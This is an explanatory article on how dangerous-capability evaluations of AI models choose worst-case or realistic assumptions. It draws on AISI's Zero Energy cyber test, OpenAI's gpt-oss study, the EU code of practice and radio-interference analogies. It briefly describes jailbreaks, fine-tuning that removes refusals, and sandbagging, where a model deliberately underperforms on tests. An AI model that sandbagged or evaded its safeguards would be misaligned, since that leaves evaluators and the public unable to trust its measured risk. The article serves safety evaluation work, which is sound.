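# Worst-case and realistic assumptions in dangerous-capability evaluations, and disputes over safety margins

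## What a safety test assumes, and why the assumptions are disputed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's computers. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside institutes run others. Evaluators can't safely test the harm itself, so they have to make assumptions about who will attack, which version of the model the attackers will use, what defences they will face and how much effort they will make. Changing those assumptions can change the conclusion, and developers, governments and researchers disagree about how pessimistic the assumptions should be.

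### One model under two sets of conditions

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published results from its hardest hacking exercise so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to take administrative control of the part that held the fictional company's research. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

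AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally block help with attacks. The network ran automated protection software but had no security team to respond to alarms, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Ordinary customers use the same models under different conditions. The public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested versions lacked, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and a live network may have staff watching it. If an evaluator gave the Zero Energy task to a public version and the model refused, that would be good evidence of what a customer gets by asking plainly, but poor evidence of the model's ability, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the work. It also wouldn't show what an attacker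 could do after bypassing the filter or stealing the model.

AISI's test has the opposite gap. It shows that the ability exists, but not how often the safeguards would stop a request or whether the model could get past security staff watching for attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the second point. He said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI removes the filters on purpose. It explained, when writing about an earlier cyber test, that it wanted to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do, and acknowledged that the public does not get models in this form.

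### The terms, in the order a test uses them

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an evaluation as having four steps. The evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some action if the model succeeds.

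Listing the harms produces a **threat model**, which states who or what could cause a harm, by what means, against which target and in what steps. A threat model might begin, "A person with no laboratory training follows a model's instructions to grow a virus." A different actor would require a different test. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno compares an actor's existing skills, money and equipment to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A model may add the rung that a state laboratory is missing and still leave a novice far from the top, so on this view how dangerous a capability is depends on who uses it.

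Every entry in a threat model needs a value. A **worst-case assumption**, also called conservative or pessimistic, sets that value at or near the most harmful level thought possible. A **realistic assumption** sets it at what one expects in practice, ideally with a range and a likelihood. Zero Energy provides both kinds of value for run time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. A defender estimating how quickly an intruder might succeed can justify using either time, provided they say which one they are using.

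The stand-in task is a **proxy**, something measurable used in place of the harm. Zero Energy's proxy was recovering one administrator's encoded password. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if success at it is *necessary* for the dangerous task. If a model could cause the harm another way, its failure proves little. Passing does not prove that a model can cause the harm, since it may lack something else the harm requires.

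**Elicitation** means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Evaluators often use a *helpful-only model*, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that they do not mistake a refusal for an inability.

**Uplift** is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. If 10 novices in 100 can complete a laboratory exercise with an internet search and 30 in 100 can with a new model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. **Marginal risk** is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If 28 of those novices could complete the exercise with a model already on the market, the new release adds only two points. This baseline changes over time. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027, and from then on a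 developer could argue that withholding a similar model prevents little harm. But many small additions can add up to a large increase in risk, even if no single release is responsible for it.

Acting on a test result requires a **capability threshold**, the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards or a halt. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a typical one: the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A **safety margin** is the distance between the level judged dangerous and the level at which a developer acts. If experts think a score of 80 on some test signals danger, a developer might act at 60, because the test is imprecise and users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The European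 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to keep such a margin.

### Three questions that arguments run together

People who dispute a test's assumptions are often answering different questions. One may be asking what the worst outcome could be, another what is likely to happen, and a third how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 people a year would attempt a certain attack with a model's help. One analyst uses the highest plausible chance of success for each attempt, 10 per cent, and predicts five successful attacks a year. Another uses the expected chance, 0.1 per cent, and predicts one in twenty years. The two may agree on every fact and differ only in which part of the range they report. Neither estimate is enough to decide whether the model should be released. One successful attack in twenty years may be tolerable if it takes a website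 down for a day, but intolerable if it starts an epidemic. More testing will not settle what is tolerable, because that depends on values and on who would bear the harm.

Haigh's comments on Zero Energy touch on all three. The test showed that a model could take over a hardened simulated network unaided. On likelihood, he judged from the defences his agency usually finds that some British businesses may well have networks that the latest models could break into without human help. His advice to repair vulnerabilities within hours rather than days assumes that the present risk is too high to accept.

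People who call a limit "unrealistic" may mean that the assumed event cannot happen, that it will hardly ever happen, or that preventing it is not worth the burden. A technical demonstration could refute the first claim. Assessing the second requires data on how often the event happens, and assessing the third requires comparing the burden of prevention with the harm avoided.

A test also cannot find "the most that could happen". The companion paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. Success at a task proves that the model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with better tools or further training. A worst-case assumption about a model's ability is therefore an evaluator's judgement of its upper limit,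 not a measurement.

### "Conservative" has a direction

AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a conservative estimate" and "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI meant that the findings may understate what the models can do, whereas a safety engineer expects a conservative estimate to err towards overstating the danger. Both uses are correct, because a conservative estimate errs on the side that does less damage to the decision at hand, and the decisions differ. An estimate should err low if it is meant to support the claim that a model can do at least X, but high if it is used to decide whether the public will be safe after a release.

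For that second decision, it is conservative to overstate an attacker's skill, but not to rely on a weak test, which can understate the model's ability by a wide margin. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, in a project named Naptime, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing effort also changes both the ability measured and the apparent speed of progress.

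A single test can err in both directions at once. The table below lists conditions that Help Net Security and Mathur report for Zero Energy. The direction of error shown for each condition is an inference, not a measurement.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the result, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| No security team and no response to alarms | Overstates the chance of success against a watched network |
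| A router fault let the models reach internal services from the start | Overstates, because an outsider must first get in |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Overstates |
| No internet access | Understates, because an attacker could look things up and fetch tools |
| No human steering the model, and a finite budget | Understates what a skilled person with the model could do |
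| No neglected old systems and no real users | Probably understates, because both give intruders openings |

These rows have no common unit, so nobody can add them up. The label "worst-case test" is therefore of little use until someone says which assumptions are pessimistic and for whose decision. Even the choice of decision can be contentious. Restricting a model that is good at hacking guards against attackers, but it also takes a tool away from defenders. Musheno argues in the CSIS guide that policy should get such models to defenders first rather than restrict them too heavily.

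### Radio interference for readers without engineering

Radio regulators have argued quantitatively about pessimistic assumptions for decades. A transmitter sends out power at a chosen frequency. A receiver tuned to that frequency picks up a tiny part of it, along with *noise*, the random electrical power that the receiver's own components and surroundings produce, heard on an old radio as the hiss between stations. The receiver can make out a signal only if it is strong enough relative to the noise. Power from another transmitter, called interference, has much the same effect as more noise, and enough of it makes the signal unreadable.

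These powers differ by factors of billions, so engineers compare them in **decibels** (dB). A power ratio *R* is 10 × log₁₀(*R*) decibels. Three decibels is about double, six is about four times, and ten is exactly ten times. A minus sign inverts the ratio, so −6 dB is about a quarter. Multiplying ratios means adding their decibels. If an engineer assumes twice the transmitted power (3 dB) and a path that lets four times as much through (6 dB), the result changes by 9 dB, a factor of about eight.

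The **interference-to-noise ratio**, or I/N, is the unwanted signal power divided by the receiver's own noise power. At an I/N of 0 dB, the two are equal, so the interference doubles the total power that a signal must overcome. At −6 dB, the interference is a quarter of the noise and raises the total by about 1 dB. At −10 dB, it raises the total by about 0.4 dB.

A **protection criterion** is the limit on how much interference other transmitters may cause to a radio service. Regulators often write it as an interference-to-noise ratio (I/N). It is a proxy in the sense defined above, because the harm that matters is a lost call or a wrong cockpit reading, and a 1 dB rise in noise does not by itself cause either. Much of the dispute is about how far the criterion is from the level of interference that would cause such harm.

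### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

In a typical dispute over radio spectrum, a newcomer asks to transmit near frequencies that an established service uses. Mobile operators did this when they launched 5G beside the band used by aircraft altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The newcomer has to show that a rare and severe harm will not occur. An AI developer with a new model is in a similar position, though the law usually requires less of it. Evidence from clean tests accumulates slowly. If 300 independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For harms that would be unacceptable at one in a million, both fields have to rely on models of how the system behaves.

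In disputes over radio interference, an established service tends to assume the nearest transmitter, at full power, pointed at the most sensitive receiver, while a newcomer assumes typical distances and equipment. Their estimates of interference can differ by a factor of thousands even when they agree on the physics. Estimates of an AI model's danger can diverge in the same way when one evaluator assumes an expert with a helpful-only model and another assumes a novice with the public one.

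The analogy is weaker for measurement. A laboratory can increase the interference to an altimeter until its reading goes wrong, and record the level. A meter can check that a transmitter stays within its licensed power. AI evaluators have no equivalent of either measurement. They have no agreed way to convert a benchmark score into a level of harm, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Unlike a transmitter, a model may also deliberately underperform when tested, which evaluators call *sandbagging*.

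The greatest difference is that attackers choose their targets. Whether an aircraft passes near a phone mast doesn't depend on how weak its altimeter is, so a radio engineer can estimate how often interference occurs by simulating thousands of random placements of masts and aircraft. (The law treats deliberate jamming as an offence, separate from the question of which services can share a band.) If one company network in a thousand has a fatal weakness, a random encounter finds it 0.1 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can scan all thousand finds it every time, so an average over networks would badly understate that attacker's chance of success. The radio engineer's method carries over better to accidents, in which nobody selects the victim. Autonomous AI systems fall between the two cases because, as Barnett and Thiergart warn, they may notice routes to harm that no human evaluator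 has listed.

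## Choosing the attacker, the model version and the testing effort

Attackers choose their targets and methods, so an evaluator has to decide which attacker to plan for before designing a test. Developers usually work backwards from the harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* lists catastrophic outcomes in three areas (chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI) and the scenarios that could lead to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) takes a similar approach to cyber attacks. It advises developers to start with the most severe outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and study precedents like NotPetya, the malware that crippled companies around the world in 2017. It then advises them to write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the steps of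 the attack and the damage, and to state the skills, tools and resources the attack requires.

Nobody could test for every terrible outcome that someone can imagine, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says there has to be a credible path to the harm. An unlikely scenario can still count if the harm would be catastrophic, but developers should avoid becoming "overly speculative". They have little history to guide them, and two competent teams may draw that line in different places. Writing the assumptions down doesn't settle which team is right, but it lets outsiders see what the teams disagree about.

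### The attacker's skill, money and time

The obvious worst-case attacker is a state-backed team with experts, money and months to work. For many scenarios, a more realistic attacker is a person with limited training who uses whatever is publicly available. It makes sense to plan for the expert team because of the damage it could do, and for novices because there are many more of them and a model may supply the knowledge they lack.

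Developers have mostly assumed a novice attacker. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds and found that they focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI tools at first, but acknowledges that they could do the greatest harm.

For a release decision, the worst case is the attacker who can do the most additional harm with the model. This isn't always the most skilled attacker, because the model adds little to the danger if an expert team could have carried out the attack without it. An evaluator may have to test several levels of skill to find the worst case.

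Money and time are easier to specify, though developers often leave them vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75 per cent for matching its testing effort to attackers' resources, but said the developer should state what resources it assumed attackers had. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, defines one kind of outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. The definition is for protecting models against theft, not for testing what they can do, but an evaluator could describe a misuser in the same way.

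### The model version

An evaluator can test the version that customers will use, a helpful-only version, or a version with further training in the harmful task itself.

Testing the customers' version gives a realistic estimate of what an ordinary user can get from the model. The argument for testing the helpful-only version is that safety training is easy to get round. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even attackers with few resources can do this through *jailbreaks* (prompts written to defeat the training) or simple further training. A test of the safety-trained version would miss abilities that those attackers could reach. The Forum adds that this reasoning holds until developers make safeguards much harder to get round. A helpful-only test therefore reflects what a realistic attacker could do as long as safeguards are easy to bypass, and would become a worst-case test if bypassing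 them became hard.

Whether to test a version with further harmful training depends largely on how the developer plans to release the model. The developer of a closed model keeps its *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, on its own computers, so an attacker would normally have to steal them to retrain the model freely. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and continue training it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Testing an open-weight model only as released is therefore optimistic, though it may reflect how most people will use the model.

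Developers can test more than one version of a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes cyber tests at three points: before the developer adds safeguards, to find the model's maximum ability; after, to see how much the safeguards reduce it; and close to release, to catch any improvement from late training. The European Commission's definition of a "model" is similarly broad and generally includes the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

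### Tools and computing budget

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps. In a worst-case test, evaluators give the model the best scaffold they can build and a large computing budget, while in a realistic test they give it what the chosen attacker could put together.

The reason to put more effort into testing is that it can change the result a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 per cent on a benchmark of software-repair tasks with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference on certain multi-step tasks than changing the model version did.

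An evaluator can't use these measurements to correct the results of other tests. The 29-point difference comes from one model on one coding benchmark, and coding is not in itself a dangerous capability. Extra effort also helps more in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports only weak gains on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from giving models more computation. The paper doesn't establish whether the models lacked the knowledge, the automated grader could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones, or the scaffold didn't suit the task.

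The argument for a limited budget is that some obstacles would stop the attacker too. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to separate three kinds of failure. Bad prompts and broken tools are easy to fix, and evaluators should assume that an attacker would fix them. Other limitations would stop some attackers but not others, depending on the circumstances. The rest are real gaps in the model's ability. Evaluators will underestimate the danger if they treat every failure as a real gap, and overestimate it if they assume that attackers can overcome them all.

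### The number of attempts

If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding each time it tries a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent. An evaluator who ran the model 12 times would have a 54 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), and might well conclude that it couldn't do the task. An attacker who could try 100 times would have a 99 per cent chance of success. In practice a model may repeat the same mistake, so the formula can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts.

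Allowing hundreds of attempts is the worst-case assumption, and allowing one or a few is often called the realistic one. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded source code can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. On a live network, each failure may alert the defenders, and in a laboratory, each may use up materials and weeks of work.

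### The defences

Worst-case tests leave out most defences, because the evaluator wants to measure what the model can do and because safeguards may fail. Realistic tests include these defences, among them the developer's filters, people watching the target, and obstacles unrelated to AI, such as the difficulty of getting dangerous materials.

Even elaborate tests tend to omit some of the obstacles that real attackers face. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks such as Zero Energy, may have no defenders. In laboratory trials that compare novices with and without a model, the organisers set the goal and provide the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum points out that real attackers would not have this help.

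If a developer concludes that a model is dangerous without safeguards but acceptable with them, it needs evidence about the safeguards as well as the model. The European Commission ties the amount of testing to how much the developer relies on a safeguard, and requires tests against people actively trying to defeat it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made all these choices explicitly before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Earlier open-weight developers had estimated possible harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI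 self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from the danger level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but without the ability to train a model of gpt-oss's quality from scratch. This last assumption was a judgement about realism. It also made the study useful for a release decision, because an attacker who could build an equivalent model would gain little from downloading this one. The study went beyond its description of the attacker in one respect, by using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which outsiders may not be able to match.

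The team gave the model two kinds of further training. One brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. The other improved its performance in each field through practice on relevant tasks, using a web browser for biology and a browser and hacking tools for cybersecurity.

They then compared the altered model with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the ordinary model. For the cyber tests, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

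The biology results show how much the choice of version can matter. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the further training, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on the team's other biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran separate tests with the team. In those tests, the further-trained model performed about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

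The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on one test of laboratory procedures. On a new troubleshooting test, it scored higher than all the other open-weight models by more than chance would explain. The team also compared those models with the released gpt-oss without browsing, the closest match to how it had tested them. On most tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

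The further training made very little difference in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints. (By the end of 2026 two newer OpenAI models could take over AISI's Zero Energy network, so that result is little evidence about current models.) The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge.

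The team also tried other ways to improve the model's score, but none added more than four percentage points. The team extrapolated the trend in the model's scores and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. The researchers thought a well-resourced group searching open-source code might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

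Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They say the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, although the company also considered threat models and available safeguards.

The team gave the open-weight rivals neither the same harmful training nor the same tools as gpt-oss, and it concedes that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was, so the comparison is cautious about how much risk gpt-oss added. But if attackers could have improved the rivals in the same way, the existing models were already more dangerous than their scores suggest, and it was less reassuring that gpt-oss was only slightly more dangerous than they were. Wallace and colleagues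 want developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small additions from successive open-weight releases can accumulate.

The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. If o3 was closer to the High level than the company believed, a model that scored slightly below o3 could also be closer to that level than believed.

### What the EU code requires

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's chapter commits developers who sign the code to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk that weak testing will underestimate a model's capabilities, and the risk that the model will deceive its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging.

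The appendix then sets two minimum requirements. First, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that can write its own scaffold and pay for further training, testing with simple prompts is not enough. Second, the test must match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, including its tools. A developer that plans to build its model into a coding assistant with access to a user's files has to test it with equivalent access, even if the model seems harmless on its own. This requirement also helps with accidents, which may involve no attacker.

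Both standards require realistic assumptions, and the chapter's definition of elicitation refers to abilities that people "can likely" attain. They are minimums, so a developer may test under more pessimistic assumptions. Evaluators must have adequate computing budgets and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

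The rule about misuse actors gives the developer considerable discretion because the developer writes the scenarios. A developer that assumes a weak attacker has less attacker capability to match in its tests. The separate requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits this discretion because it applies regardless of which attacker the developer assumes. It is still hard to know what a well-funded criminal group can do with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

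### Why the worst result is only a lower bound

Even if evaluators follow the code carefully and report the most dangerous thing they got a model to do, Barnett and Thiergart's point about lower bounds applies. The evaluators have tried a limited set of prompts, tools and training methods, and an attacker who can use all of those may also find others. Leaving aside flukes and leaked test answers, the worst recorded result is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case.

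The size of the gap between the two is unknown, but there are ordinary reasons to expect one. Wallace and colleagues list several in their own study, including small training datasets and simple tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used a single scaffold and a deliberately simple method, and describes its results as a "conservative lower bound" on what extra computation could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum adds that evaluators usually test models one at a time. An attacker could succeed where each model fails alone by using one for ideas and another to work out the details.

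Helpful-only versions, better tools and further training can all raise the lower bound on what a model is known to be capable of, but evaluators have no established method for finding an upper bound with confidence. A developer that reports a model failing at a task even in a worst-case test has evidence only about the methods it tried. It must argue separately that an attacker would not find a better one.

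### Whether unlimited elicitation describes a real attacker

One reply is that evaluators could always try harder, and that a test with unlimited effort would not represent any real attacker. This is right about unlimited effort, because an attacker with unlimited money and expertise could train a new model, so the release of the old one would make no difference. A developer that assumed such an attacker also could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, since the attacker could modify either to do whatever was needed.

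Even with ordinary budgets, evaluators who use methods a realistic attacker lacks may get a higher result than that attacker could achieve. Their result then can't be treated as a lower bound for that attacker. OpenAI's use of its internal training methods may have produced results that some gpt-oss users could not match. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends basing the testing effort on what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives.

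Even when testers assume an attacker with limited resources, they may underestimate what that attacker could do. OpenAI's team fixed its attacker's resources and still thought its testing might have fallen short of what someone could achieve with them. Attackers may also have years to work on a model that testers had only weeks to study. The Forum warns that techniques often improve rapidly after a release, and suggests leaving a buffer for this or giving test results an expiry date. Once a skilled user publishes a better scaffold, a novice can download it, so the relevant limit for a novice is the best method in circulation during the model's life.

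Evaluators can estimate roughly how close they are to the limit of a model's abilities by increasing the effort in steps and watching the score. In the gpt-oss cyber tests, several methods added four points or less, which is fair evidence, though not proof, that the team was near the limit of what anyone could do with that model and the tools of 2025. A score can also stop rising because all the methods tried share a weakness. For instance, more attempts with GPT-4 Turbo's original tools might never have revealed the ability that the Naptime tools brought out.

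## How several pessimistic assumptions combine

A risk estimate may contain half a dozen uncertain values once an evaluator has chosen an attacker, a model version, a testing effort and a set of defences. If each value is cautious, the estimate is usually far more cautious than any one of them. Risk analysts call this **compounding conservatism**. Its size depends on how many values the calculation multiplies together, how uncertain they are, and whether they tend to be high at the same time.

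### Why several cautious values make an extreme one

Suppose a risk is the product of several uncertain inputs, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage each success causes. An input's *95th percentile* is the value it has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, which seems a sensible cautious choice for a single input. But independent inputs are rarely all high together, so the risk has much less than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the product of their 95th percentiles.

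The effect is easiest to calculate when each input is *lognormal*, meaning its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Such an input is always positive and has a long tail of high values. Taking logarithms turns the product of the inputs into a sum. Suppose there are *n* independent inputs whose logarithms all have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so setting every input to its 95th percentile puts the sum *n* × 1.645σ above its median.

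The spread of the sum grows more slowly than that, because a high value of one input often coincides with a low value of another. For independent quantities the squares of the standard deviations add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √*n* × σ. Dividing one by the other gives the number of standard deviations by which the cautious product exceeds its median:

(*n* × 1.645σ) / (√*n* × σ) = 1.645√*n*

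| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the median | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true product is higher | Percentile for each input that would put the product at its 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 95th |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 88th |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8th | about 1 in 460 | 83rd |
| 5 | 3.68 | 99.99th | about 1 in 8,500 | 77th |

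An analyst who wants 95 per cent confidence in the product of five such inputs should therefore set each one at about its 77th percentile.

All this assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 95th percentile of the product. With five inputs and a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, it gives about the 98th. Anyone who objects to compounding therefore has to show that the inputs are roughly independent.

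### A radio example

Radio engineers work in decibels, which are logarithmic, so they add terms that other analysts would multiply. An interference estimate might have five independent terms: the transmitter's power, the direction of its antenna, the loss along the path, the loss through buildings and the receiver's sensitivity. If each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 dB, its 95th percentile is 6.58 dB above its median, and adding the five 95th percentiles gives a total 32.9 dB above the median. But the 95th percentile of the sum is only 14.7 dB above the median (6.58 × √5). The difference of 18.2 dB is a factor of about 66 in power, so an engineer who added the cautious values would limit a new transmitter to about 1/66 of the power that a 95 per cent standard would allow.

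Regulators use calculations of this kind. *Risk Assessment in Spectrum Policy* (Ward-Bailey, 2015) reports that Julius Knapp, then chief engineer of the US Federal Communications Commission, told a conference that interference studies had generally used worst-case values. Pierre de Vries, in a paper for Silicon Flatirons' *International Spectrum Workshop* (2017), points out that one can nearly always construct a worse case. In a study of weather-satellite receivers, changing just one input, phones' transmitting power, to a more realistic figure shrank the protected zones by 21 to 89 per cent. The complaint about combining worst-case values recurs in the dispute over aircraft altimeters.

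### A chain of steps to misuse

Suppose an attacker has to complete four steps to cause harm. An analyst who gives each step a 0.1 chance of success gets an overall chance of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, which is one in 10,000. A colleague who gives each step a 0.3 chance gets 0.0081, or about one in 123. Their estimates differ by a factor of three at each step and by a factor of 81 overall.

Optimistic assumptions compound in the same way. A third analyst who puts each step at 0.03 gets a result about 120 times lower than the first analyst's, even if no single estimate looks reckless.

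A probability can't exceed 1, so if a step would really succeed half the time, a pessimistic estimate can overstate its chance of success by at most a factor of two. Estimates of the number of attackers or of sums of money have no such limit.

### When the attacker can choose the route

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps is valid only if each one is *conditional*, meaning the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps also completes that one. Analysts often use the average chance at each step instead, which is correct only if success at one step is unrelated to success at the next.

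Suppose one company network in ten is so neglected that all four steps of an attack succeed, while the other nine block every step. The average chance of success at each step is 0.1, and multiplying the four averages still gives 0.0001. But an attacker who picks a network at random succeeds one time in ten, which is a thousand times that product, because the weaknesses occur together. The pessimistic colleague's 0.0081 is also too low, so pessimistic assumptions at every step can still underestimate the overall risk.

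Attackers can also choose their route, which makes this worse and makes the steps dependent on each other even when the weaknesses are independent. An attacker who can look ahead chooses a first step that leads to an easy second one, so actual attempts concentrate where the whole chain is weakest.

Attackers may also have several ways to complete the same step. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of both obtaining and delivering a biological agent. If an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27. With three such routes at each of the four steps, the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.0001 to about 0.005. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a simple product understates the risk wherever routes can substitute for one another.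 They acknowledge that experts disagree about how many real alternatives attackers have.

Cyber-insurance models sometimes assume independence to keep calculations manageable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that this assumption can understate extreme losses, especially when one attack spreads across connected systems.

### The dispute over cancer risks

In the 1980s and 1990s, American regulators argued about how cautious assumptions compound. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to estimate how many cancers a chemical would cause, usually from studies of animals given far higher doses than people receive. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), objected that the agency took the cautious option at almost every stage. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its "maximum individual risk" was the risk to someone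 who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. The agency converted doses from mice to humans by surface area instead of weight, which raised the risk estimate about 13-fold, and it counted benign tumours along with malignant ones.

Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor uses twice the expected value for each, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. They cited a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts considered two possible values for each of three factors. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and the EPA would have chosen the highest under its usual procedure.

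High estimates do more damage when they exaggerate some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may drive people to A, the more dangerous chemical. An AI developer that assumed an expert attacker in its biology tests and a novice in its cyber tests would have similar trouble deciding which danger to address first.

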